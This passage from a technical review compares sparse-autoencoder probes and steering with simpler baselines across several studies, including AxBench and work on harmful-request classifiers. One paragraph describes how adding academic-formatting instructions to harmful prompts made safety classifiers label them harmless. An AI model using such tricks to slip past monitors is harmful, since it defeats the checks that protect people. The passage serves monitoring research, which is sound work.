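If *P* is the set of baselines and *S* the set of SAE probes, the result is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}^{\,test}_{P \cup S} - \text{AUC}^{\,test}_{P}$$

Suppose logistic regression is the best baseline, with a validation score of 0.91 and a test score of 0.90, and an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.88. A practitioner would switch to the SAE probe because of its higher validation score and lose 0.02 on the test. If the SAE probe had scored 0.89 in validation, the practitioner would have kept logistic regression and Δ would be zero.

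When validation data decide which probe to use, a new method raises the test score only if its good results carry over to examples that played no part in choosing it. If we instead trained many SAE probes and reported the best test score, Δ could never be negative, because adding probes to a group can't lower its best score. Even probes that guessed at random would sometimes seem to help.

The procedure has a drawback for SAEs, because each added SAE probe could do well in validation by luck and displace a better baseline. The team acknowledges this, but it also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes still did worse on average.

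### Results in each setting

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected this, since a dense probe has little trouble learning from plentiful, clean data. They had expected SAEs to have an advantage in the harder settings.

| Setting | What the team varied | How it compared the methods | Average effect of using SAEs |
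|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Quiver of arrows | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Loss |

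In some conditions the procedure chose SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, so they had many opportunities to improve the results. The count was this high partly because the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes. Ties were common at the smallest training sizes, where many methods had perfect validation scores.

The change from the sprint is largest for label noise, which had been the SAEs' best setting. Flipping labels also corrupts the validation data, so the team couldn't rely on the quiver procedure to choose a probe and compared two fixed probes instead. The SAE probe still scored higher than logistic regression on many noisy datasets, but not on average. However, the sprint counted wins and used 100 latents from the largest SAE, while the later study averaged the scores and used 128 latents from the smallest. The later result shows that SAE probes don't reliably help when labels are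 bad, though they may still help on some kinds of task.

On Llama 3.1 8B, SAE probes again did not improve average performance in the first four settings, although they helped more on a few datasets than they had on any dataset with Gemma. The team did not repeat the covariate-shift test on Llama.

### The living-room latent

In the covariate-shift setting, the test texts were out-of-distribution but the question stayed the same. The team translated the test texts for three of the eight datasets. For three others, it changed the spelling or form of people's names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two were existing, deliberately extreme versions of grammar and logical entailment tests. Logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe overall, as it later did in Smith and colleagues' test on harmful requests.

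Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The SAE probes might have relied on latents that were only spuriously related to the label, or on sensible latents that stopped working on the new texts.

To test the first explanation, the team took three datasets on which the SAE probes had generalised badly and tried removing latents that might be spurious. For each dataset, it trained a probe with eight latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, taking the distribution shift into account. The team then dropped latents from the bottom of the ranking. Keeping only the top latent raised the OOD AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. It did not help on the third, where the task is to tell whether a historical figure was a politician and the probe seemed to need all eight latents. Even the two improvements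 recovered only a small part of the lost performance, so spurious latents were probably not the main cause.

The task in one of these datasets is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room", and the results support the second explanation. One SAE latent is described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". By itself, this latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same kind of text in French. The team had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one.

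The description was right about what activates the latent, but a reader would naturally take it to cover living rooms in any language. During the sprint, Kantamneni and Engels had found the same problem with a latent for "control group", which was perfect in English but inactive on the Spanish, German and French translations. They attributed this to Google DeepMind having trained the SAEs on mostly English text. Dense probes did much better on the translated datasets, even though they too were trained on English examples. The model's activations must therefore contain something the languages share that these latents do not capture.

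o1 ranked a latent described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last for the living-room task, but it scored 0.648 on the French texts, slightly better than the living-room latent's 0.640. The team suspects that the description is inaccurate or that the French test set has its own spurious pattern.

### Anthropic's biology classifier

The study also had to account for Anthropic's more favourable result. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests about biological weapons. They presented the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

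For their best SAE probes, the researchers took each latent's maximum across the prompt (max-pooling), and they did the same for each dimension of the raw activations. On test prompts written by a language model, the SAE probes did about as well as the raw-activation probes or slightly better. On the "human" prompts, probes on Claude 3 Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better than probes on its latents.

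SAEs had their largest advantage on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded as strings of characters. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, against 0.90 for raw activations, the reverse of the living-room result. Anthropic had trained the SAE on a data mix weighted heavily towards biology, so its latents may have been unusually suitable for the task.

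Bricken and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's error alone, and these did about as well as probes on the latents or the full activations. One possible reason is that the sparsity penalty makes latents too weak, so that, as in the toy example, a trace of each one remains in the error. Wherever the latents did worse than the full activations, adding the error back eliminated the difference.

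The researchers used the latents to find a weakness in the classifiers. One latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, which appeared mostly in the harmless training prompts, so the probe associated that latent with harmlessness. The researchers wrote three such instructions and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe then classified almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless. Phrases they derived from single dimensions of the raw activations worked far less well.

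Single dimensions are a weak baseline, though. A dense probe, which uses all the dimensions, is stronger, and Kantamneni and colleagues used one to find faults in two of their datasets.

### Pooling across tokens

Max-pooling raw activations has a similar weakness. If one token has the activation (3, −3) and another has (−3, 3), taking the maximum of each dimension gives (3, 3), which resembles neither token. Max-pooling suits SAE latents better because each latent has its own direction and is usually inactive, so its maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that max-pooling made SAE probes much better and raw-activation probes worse. Anthropic's comparison used max-pooling for both, which favored the SAE probes over the baseline.

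Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baseline a better way, an attention-pooled probe. It learns two directions, *q* and *v*, and computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token *t*. Its product with *v* measures how strongly that token indicates a "yes", as in an ordinary linear probe. Its product with *q* determines how much weight the token gets, and the weights add up to 1. For example, if a text has three tokens whose products with *v* are −1, −1 and 2, a plain average gives 0. If their products with *q* are 0, 0 and 3, the last token gets about 91% of the weight and the score is about 1.73. The probe can therefore give most of the weight to one informative token in a long text, without treating the dimensions separately.

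The team then counted how often SAE probes beat the baselines on a random sample of its datasets:

| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Last-token or max-pooled, chosen on validation data | Last-token or attention-pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

SAEs look nine times better in the middle row than in the first, but there the SAE probe uses the whole text while the baseline uses only the last token. In the last row, both probes use all the tokens. For example, in detecting hate speech, the last-token baseline had an AUROC of 0.722, the best SAE probe 0.788 and the attention-pooled probe 0.812. On tweets expressing happiness, the best SAE probe stayed just ahead of the attention-pooled probe, at 0.853 against 0.851.

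These win rates come from few datasets. The study gives the sample as 60, but its table of scores lists 46, and the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five datasets. The team also had no access to Anthropic's data, so it could not check whether an attention-pooled probe would have closed the gap there. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

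### Using every latent

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) published another favourable result, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, in the same month as the 113-dataset study. They also used Gemma Scope but built their probes differently. They added up each latent's activity over the whole text, then set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. They gave all of these values to the probe, without selecting a few latents first.

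On toxic comments in several languages, these probes had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90 (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the probe flags). Probes on the raw activations had 0.80 to 0.85, and probes limited to a few latents had 0.75 to 0.80. But the raw-activation probes again used only the last token. The team also compared probes across language pairs, which included training on one language and testing on another. Averaged over those pairs, the probes with a few latents did better than those with all of them.

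Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion to ones and zeros with their max-pooled probes, and it made them worse. They kept the maximum instead of the sum and selected 128 latents, so this wasn't an exact replication. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the two studies need not contradict each other, since they differ in data, pooling, choice of latents and baselines. It warns against explaining the disagreement by pooling alone, because both studies used some form of it.

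Even if the advantage Gallifant and colleagues reported held up against a stronger baseline, it wouldn't show that probing a handful of meaningful latents helps. Their probe has at least 16,000 inputs, so it lacks the protection that using only a few was supposed to give, and people can't easily interpret it.

### Monitoring larger models

Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, tested SAE probes on a much larger model, a version of GPT-4o, with an SAE of about 512,000 latents. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, false answers to obscure factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat probes on the last token's raw activation, though they did worse on film reviews when training data were scarce. The study included no attention-pooled baseline, so its main comparison resembles the middle row of the table above.

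Tillman and Mossing also compared SAE probes with "prompted probing", which needs no SAE. They add a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and train a linear probe on the activation that follows. This lets the model gather the relevant information in one place. Prompted probing needed less training data than the SAE probes and did about as well when data were plentiful. It also generalised better overall. In two of four tests on a different kind of text, SAE probes generalised worse than the plain last-token probe, and they did poorly when the training texts were in English and the test texts were not. Prompted probing takes more computing to run because the model has to process the passage again. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend SAE probes when that extra computing is unavailable but there are enough resources to train an SAE.

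A few meaningful latents might also help detect rare misbehaviour, where a monitor may have only a handful of examples to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 latents, on 1 to 10 positive examples and up to 1,750 negative ones. One task was to detect dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Using all the negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average compared with balanced training sets. This result applies to probes in general and gives no particular reason to prefer SAEs.

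The strongest result for SAE probes comes from the work on personal information that Google DeepMind cited as a counterexample. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built for the Japanese technology group Rakuten. The filter marks names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages to an AI agent. The companies could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained the probes on synthetic messages, and the probes then had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. The probes use the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model.

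SAE probes found more of the personal information in real messages than any other kind of probe, including attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively. They were also less affected by wrong labels, even in English. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. But Goodfire also tested a standard method, fine-tuning a smaller language model for the task. That model did just as well as the SAE probes at finding the exact text to remove, and better when a partial match was enough.

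Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of earlier tests. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger. Its SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the model, and the probes labelled individual tokens instead of whole texts. The Japanese data may have mattered too, since the advantage disappeared on English alone. Goodfire had trained its main SAE on both languages, which might have avoided the problem with the living-room latent.

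The type of classifier may be another reason. Goodfire used collections of decision trees for both its SAE probes and its ordinary activation probes, after finding that these worked best. A decision tree usually splits on one input at a time, which suits latents better than raw dimensions. Bricken and colleagues had found that latents did better than raw activations in decision trees. Kantamneni and colleagues tried XGBoost only on raw activations, so their comparison may have missed this advantage.

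### Would a better SAE do better?

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Probes on the newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. Over the same period, SAEs became clearly better at reconstructing activations at a given sparsity. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that reconstruction quality may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

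A reader of the *Takeaways* post argued that even an ideal SAE might lose to the baselines on this test. The model may not represent the relevant concept at layer 20, or may not represent it as a direction at any layer, or the concept may combine more latents than the probe is allowed to use. In each case, a dense probe can still combine many weak clues. Someone replied that using one layer for every task did somewhat favour the baselines, but doubted that it made a big difference. The study acknowledges that a model's "true" concepts might give probes only a mild advantage, and recommends tests on simple models whose true features researchers already know.

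*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports such a test, using artificial activations made from known features, so a perfect SAE would have a latent for each one. Linear probes on the activations identified the features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The gap can't come from testing the SAE on the wrong concepts, as it might with human labels. But the probes had correct labels and abundant data, conditions in which Kantamneni and colleagues had always expected SAEs to lose.

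Part of the problem may be the encoder, which chooses the active latents in a single step. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests a slower method that finds the best sparse combination for each activation separately. On eight text datasets, probes on an ordinary SAE's latents never did better than probes on raw activations. Probes using the slower method did better on six, and their average gain across all eight was 0.2 percentage points. A better encoder may therefore remove the SAE's disadvantage, but the gain over probes on raw activations is very small.

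Researchers now use the 113 datasets to test new SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that one of its SAEs on Gemma 2 2B reaches an average AUROC of 0.79 with a single latent and 0.86 with five. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats earlier SAEs on the probing tasks in SAEBench, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

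## AxBench: steering and concept detection

The SAE probes in the 113-dataset study could use labelled examples to choose their latents and could combine up to 128 of them. Many people instead search the latent descriptions for a concept, pick one matching latent, and then monitor or amplify it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), which appeared a few weeks before the probing study, tested this simpler use. It compared SAE latents with about a dozen other methods at detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. The latents did poorly at both. Prompting was the best way to steer, and difference-in-means (DiffMean) had the highest average score for detection.

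Earlier comparisons had covered only a few steering methods on small problems, and their results for SAEs were mixed. In one favourable case, SAEs offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from using regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. Wu and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would work for any concept a person could describe in words and would test methods on full answers to ordinary requests.

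### How the benchmark is built

The concepts come from the SAEs themselves. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents at each of four places: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Both models were the instruction-tuned versions, which Google had trained to follow users' requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then produced most of the data for each concept. Wu and colleagues illustrate the process with the Golden Gate Bridge:

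1. **Genre.** GPT-4o-mini decides whether the concept belongs to text, code or mathematics. The bridge belongs to text. This step matters more for a concept such as syntax errors in code, where the examples should contain faulty code and not essays about it.
2. **Positive examples.** GPT-4o-mini answers 72 instructions from that genre and works the concept into every answer. Asked what to pack for a weekend away, it might recommend a windproof jacket for walking across the bridge.
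3. **Negative examples.** Gemma answers 72 instructions from all three genres in its usual way. Every concept shares these negatives, which saves money.
4. **Hard negatives.** GPT-4o-mini lists phrases related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes answers that use the wrong meaning. For the Golden Gate Bridge, it might write about a dental bridge or the card game. These examples appear only in the test data.

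Each concept has 144 training examples. An example costs less than $0.00006 to generate, so the whole set costs less than a cent. Wu and colleagues kept the sets this small so that the methods trained on them would be practical alternatives to an SAE.

The hard negatives also check for a confound in the training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a classifier could do well in training just by telling the two models' text apart. Because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, a classifier that had learned only to recognise that model's style would misclassify them as positive.

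Taking the concepts from the SAE's own descriptions helps the SAE, because each concept has a latent that is supposed to match it. In Google DeepMind's test, by contrast, no single latent in the original SAEs matched harmful intent. But the choice also makes the SAE's results depend on the accuracy of its descriptions. If a description is wrong, the other methods can still learn the concept it names, because GPT-4o-mini writes their training data to fit the description, while the SAE's latent is fixed.

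### The competing methods

Most of the methods supply a single direction *w* and use it in the same two ways. To steer, they add *w* to the activations at a chosen strength α. To detect a concept, they score each token's activation *h* by its product with *w*, and the highest score in the text becomes the score of the text:

$$\text{score} = \max_i\,(h_i \cdot w)$$

Wu and colleagues take the maximum only after combining the dimensions into a score, so DiffMean and the linear probe avoid the problem that max-pooling caused for raw activations in Anthropic's biology test. The methods differ mainly in how they find *w*:

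- **DiffMean** takes its two averages over all the tokens of the positive and negative examples, then scales the difference to length 1.
- **The linear probe** learns a *w* that predicts whether a token comes from a positive or a negative example. Every token of a positive answer counts as positive, including words like "the".
- **SAE** is the latent whose description supplied the concept. It detects with its encoder direction, bias and threshold, and steers with its decoder direction. It uses none of the 144 examples.
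- **SAE-A** ignores the descriptions. It scores every latent in the dictionary on the 144 labelled examples and keeps the one with the highest AUROC.

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, is Wu and colleagues' own method. It trains one direction to do both jobs. For each token it computes a detection value $a_i$, averages the *k* largest values in the text, and adds *w* to every token at that strength:

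$$a_i = \max(0,\, h_i \cdot w), \qquad h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

Training adjusts *w* to make the model more likely to produce the example answer with this edit in place. It also penalises detection values outside the top *k*, which favours a direction that responds to only a few tokens. Suppose five tokens have detection values of 4, 0.5, 0, 2 and 0, and *k* is 2. The two largest average 3, so the method adds 3*w* to all five activations, and the remaining 0.5 counts towards the penalty. After training, ReFT-r1 detects and steers in the same way as DiffMean.

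The other main competitors for steering are established ways of changing a model's behaviour:

- **Prompting** has a language model write an instruction that asks for the concept, and puts it before the user's request. In the detection test, the prompting baseline asks a language model to rate how strongly the concept is present.
- **Full fine-tuning** continues training all the model's weights on the positive examples. Wu and colleagues tried it only on the 2B model.
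- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and learns a small correction, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. The matrices *B* and *A* are thin. For a *W* with 2,000 rows and columns, a correction of rank 4 has 16,000 numbers to learn, compared with 4 million in *W*.
- **LoReFT** edits activations instead of weights. It replaces the part of an activation that lies along a few learned directions and leaves the rest unchanged:

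$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Vh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of *R* are the learned directions, *Rh* is the activation's current position along them, and *Vh* + *b* is the new position. LoReFT can therefore edit each activation differently, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to all of them.

### Detection results

Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* gives the average AUROC over 500 concepts at each layer. It includes a "bag of words" baseline, a classifier that counts the words in a text and does not use the model's activations.

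| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
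| SAE | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

The SAE latent has an AUROC of 0.695, which means it ranks about three in ten pairs of texts in the wrong order, compared with about one in seventeen for DiffMean.

Choosing the latent with labelled examples removes most of the SAE's disadvantage. SAE-A, which does this with the same dictionary as SAE, has a mean score 0.222 higher. So for a typical concept, the dictionary contained a latent that could detect it fairly well, but often not the one with the matching description. The descriptions also seem to explain why SAE scored about 0.1 lower on the larger model, since SAE-A's scores hardly changed there.

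Luck is unlikely to account for SAE-A's result. Among thousands of latents, a few will fit 144 examples by chance, but they would not keep doing so on test examples that weren't used to choose them. It is less clear what the chosen latents represent. A latent for San Francisco, or for tourist attractions in general, could separate answers about the Golden Gate Bridge from Gemma's ordinary answers, and it would also stay inactive on a hard negative about dental bridges. SAE-A's score therefore shows only that the SAE usually has a latent close enough to the concept for this test, not that it has one for each of the 500 concepts.

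SAE-A also loses the main appeal of an SAE, which is finding concepts without labelled data. Anyone with the 144 examples can compute DiffMean from them in one step, without training an SAE, and get a slightly better detector.

A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, did about as well as the best single latent, and better at two of the four layers. Many of the concepts must therefore be easy to recognise from vocabulary alone, despite the hard negatives. That makes the SAE's 0.695 look worse, but it also limits what the benchmark can show about the leading methods. They all score within 0.03 of a classifier that uses no information from the model, so their order here might not hold for subtler concepts such as deception.

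### How steering is scored

For steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model everyday requests from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing chat models, and steered it while it answered. A language model acting as judge then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales. The concept score measures how well the answer includes the concept, the instruction score how well it relates to the request, and the fluency score how well it reads. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

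$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the scores is zero, *H* is zero. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg while the model is being steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge:

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice on eggs, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good advice, with a passing mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
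| Good advice, with the bridge worked in throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A fluent essay on the bridge, no eggs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The harmonic mean gives zero to a model that completely ignores either the steering or the user, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

The result depends heavily on the steering strength α. The answer looks like the first row of the table if α is too low, and like the last row or breaks down into repetition if α is too high. Wu and colleagues tried a range of strengths on ten requests per concept. They used five of the requests to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five, so that a method couldn't benefit from a strength that happened to suit the test requests.

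An answer without a zero must score between 1 and 2, so the average also limits how often steering could have worked at all. The SAE's mean of 0.165 implies that between about 8% and 17% of its answers avoided a zero. For prompting, whose mean was 0.894, the share was between 45% and 89%.

### Steering results

The next table gives each method's average steering and detection scores. It also includes two other methods that find a single direction. PCA takes the direction along which the activations on positive examples vary most. LAT (linear artificial tomography) pairs activations at random and takes the main direction of the differences within the pairs.

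| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Neither the SAE nor DiffMean steered the models nearly well enough to replace prompting. The SAE also scored far below both kinds of lightweight fine-tuning, and it scored below DiffMean by an amount that varied with the layer. At layer 10 of the smaller model, DiffMean scored 0.297 and the SAE 0.177, while at layer 31 of the larger model they scored 0.158 and 0.140.

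The full title of the AxBench paper says that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs. In the steering tests, prompting and DiffMean did, but the SAE beat LAT, PCA and the linear probe, all of which had used examples of the concept. The linear probe had done very well in the detection tests.

The probe was almost the best detector in the table but the worst steering method. One possible reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction the model adds to the activation when the concept is present. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to an activation, and the second coordinate also varies widely for unrelated reasons. A good detector will learn to ignore the noisy second coordinate, so its direction will be close to (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the activation reproduces only half of the concept's usual contribution. DiffMean averages out the noise, so its direction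 is close to (1, 1).

SAE-A shows the same separation between detection and steering. Choosing latents with labelled data raised the detection score by 0.222 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent that is active when the model reads about a bridge does not necessarily make the model write about bridges when amplified. The dictionaries might therefore have contained better latents for steering, which Wu and colleagues missed by selecting for the wrong property. Later researchers did find better latents for steering, and Jørgensen and Hansen report that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

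How the latents were applied was a less promising explanation. Anthropic had clamped its Golden Gate Bridge latent at a fixed value, whereas Wu and colleagues added the latent's direction to the activations. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping on the Gemma models, and it did no better than addition.

### How much the descriptions are to blame

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor latent descriptions may have hurt the SAEs' results, and they planned to add new tasks as better ways of describing latents appeared. A description may hold only for English, as with the living-room latent. It can also cover one theme in the examples that activate a latent most strongly and miss what the latent does elsewhere.

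SAE-A shows roughly how well the SAE could detect concepts with better latent descriptions. If every description led to the latent that SAE-A chose, the SAE would score about 0.917, a respectable result but below DiffMean and the probe. There is no such estimate for steering, because SAE-A selected latents by how well they detect concepts. Steering might improve a great deal with descriptions of what each latent makes the model write, instead of which texts activate it.

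The caveat is a stronger defense of the dictionaries than of SAEs as people used them in early 2025. Someone who wanted to steer Gemma without collecting examples had to rely mostly on the feature descriptions, and AxBench measured the results of doing that.

### Whether prompting is a fair baseline

Developers train chat models extensively to follow instructions, and the steering test scores a model on whether it includes a requested topic. Prompting therefore uses an ability the model already has, while a steering vector has to alter a computation that nobody designed to be steered. On this view, prompting's better result reflects instruction tuning more than the quality of SAEs.

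The scores by model size give this objection some support. Prompting averaged about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. The SAE averaged about 0.16 on the 2B model and 0.17 on the 9B model, and ReFT-r1 did slightly worse on the larger model.

However, the source of the prompt's advantage doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model to mention a topic. A prompt takes fewer resources than an SAE and works better, so an SAE would need some other advantage to be worth using. Wu and colleagues name several weaknesses of prompting and fine-tuning that could provide one: users can get round a prompt with a jailbreak, further training can undo fine-tuning, and neither method lets people see how it changes the model. The main steering test measures none of these weaknesses. It covers only ordinary requests from cooperative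 users, where prompting should work best. A test in which users try to defeat the steering could produce a different ranking.

The objection also does not apply to DiffMean and ReFT-r1, the other methods that beat the SAE. They use no prompt and change activations by adding a single direction, as the SAE does. ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high as the SAE. Since the edits have the same form, the difference must come from the directions and how well each one matches the concept.

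Later entries on the benchmark's steering leaderboard strengthen this point. HyperSteer (Sun et al.) trains a separate network to turn a written description into a steering vector. It scored 0.742 and 1.091 on the two layers where it has results, slightly above prompting's 0.731 and 1.075. RePS, which trains a steering vector on comparisons between better and worse answers, averaged 0.720 across all four layers. So adding a single direction can match prompting, even on the larger model, if the direction is trained for steering. The best SAE entry, which filters out latents that have little effect on the output, averaged 0.508 on the two 9B layers.

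### Building a dictionary from labels

An SAE supplies thousands of directions at once, while DiffMean and ReFT-r1 produce one direction per requested concept. Wu and colleagues also tried to remove this advantage. They generated training data for 16,000 concepts and trained a ReFT-r1 direction and a DiffMean direction for each. They call this supervised dictionary learning. According to Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository, new data cost less than a cent per concept, so a set of that size would cost less than $160. The resulting directions can be used in place of an ordinary SAE's dictionary. Anyone can browse the ReFT-r1 directions for Gemma 2 9B on Neuronpedia's *AxBench* page, in the same format as SAE latents.

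An SAE finds directions first, and a language model then guesses what each one means. A supervised dictionary starts with a description, and a language model writes examples that are used to find the direction. This makes a poor match between description and direction less likely, because the description determines the training data.

Such a dictionary can contain only the concepts on its list, though, and Wu and colleagues took their list from the descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents. To do without the SAE altogether, someone would have to write the list another way. Writing one is easy for familiar topics such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and much harder for concepts that a model uses but nobody has named.

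## Choosing better latents for steering

AxBench left open whether SAE latents steered badly because their directions are poor or because the wrong latents were chosen. Later studies found that steering performance depends heavily on which latents are used. Even the best-chosen latents still steer much worse than directions trained specifically for steering.

### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish two roles a latent can have. A latent may respond to a pattern in the text the model is reading, or push the model towards writing certain words. Few latents do both well. AxBench's descriptions mostly covered the first role, but its steering test depended on the second.

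To measure each role, Arad and colleagues first list the words a latent ought to promote. They multiply its direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token, a technique called the logit lens, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens as a list ℓ. Then they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and take the most activating token from each. If *T* is the set of those tokens, the input score is the share of them that appear in the list:

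$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, the model reads a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") while the latent gets a boost of ten times the largest latent activation. Let *r* be the rank of the best-placed token from ℓ among the model's predictions, *p* its probability, and |*V*| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{boosted} - P_{normal}$$

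The rank term is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the output score is roughly the probability of the latent's highest-ranked token after the boost. Computing the score takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU and requires no examples of the concept.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it has no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeats "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Steering with it produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

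Latents in the first half of the model tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while the pattern reverses in the last third. In between, both scores are low. The layer 20 latents that AxBench tested are about halfway through the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, so many of them probably had little direct effect on the model's words.

A later paper, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a latent's two roles often differ in meaning too. An AI agent described both what activates each latent and what the latent makes the model write. Where both descriptions were reliable, they differed in meaning for 70.7% of latents. For example, a latent might respond to cats but promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". Someone who amplified it to get text about cats would not get what they wanted, even though the description of what activates it was correct.

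### What the filter gained on AxBench

Arad and colleagues reran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped latents with low output scores. The table shows their results with and without the strictest filter, next to some of AxBench's own scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
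| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but much of the gain was already present in their own rerun, before filtering. Compared with that rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

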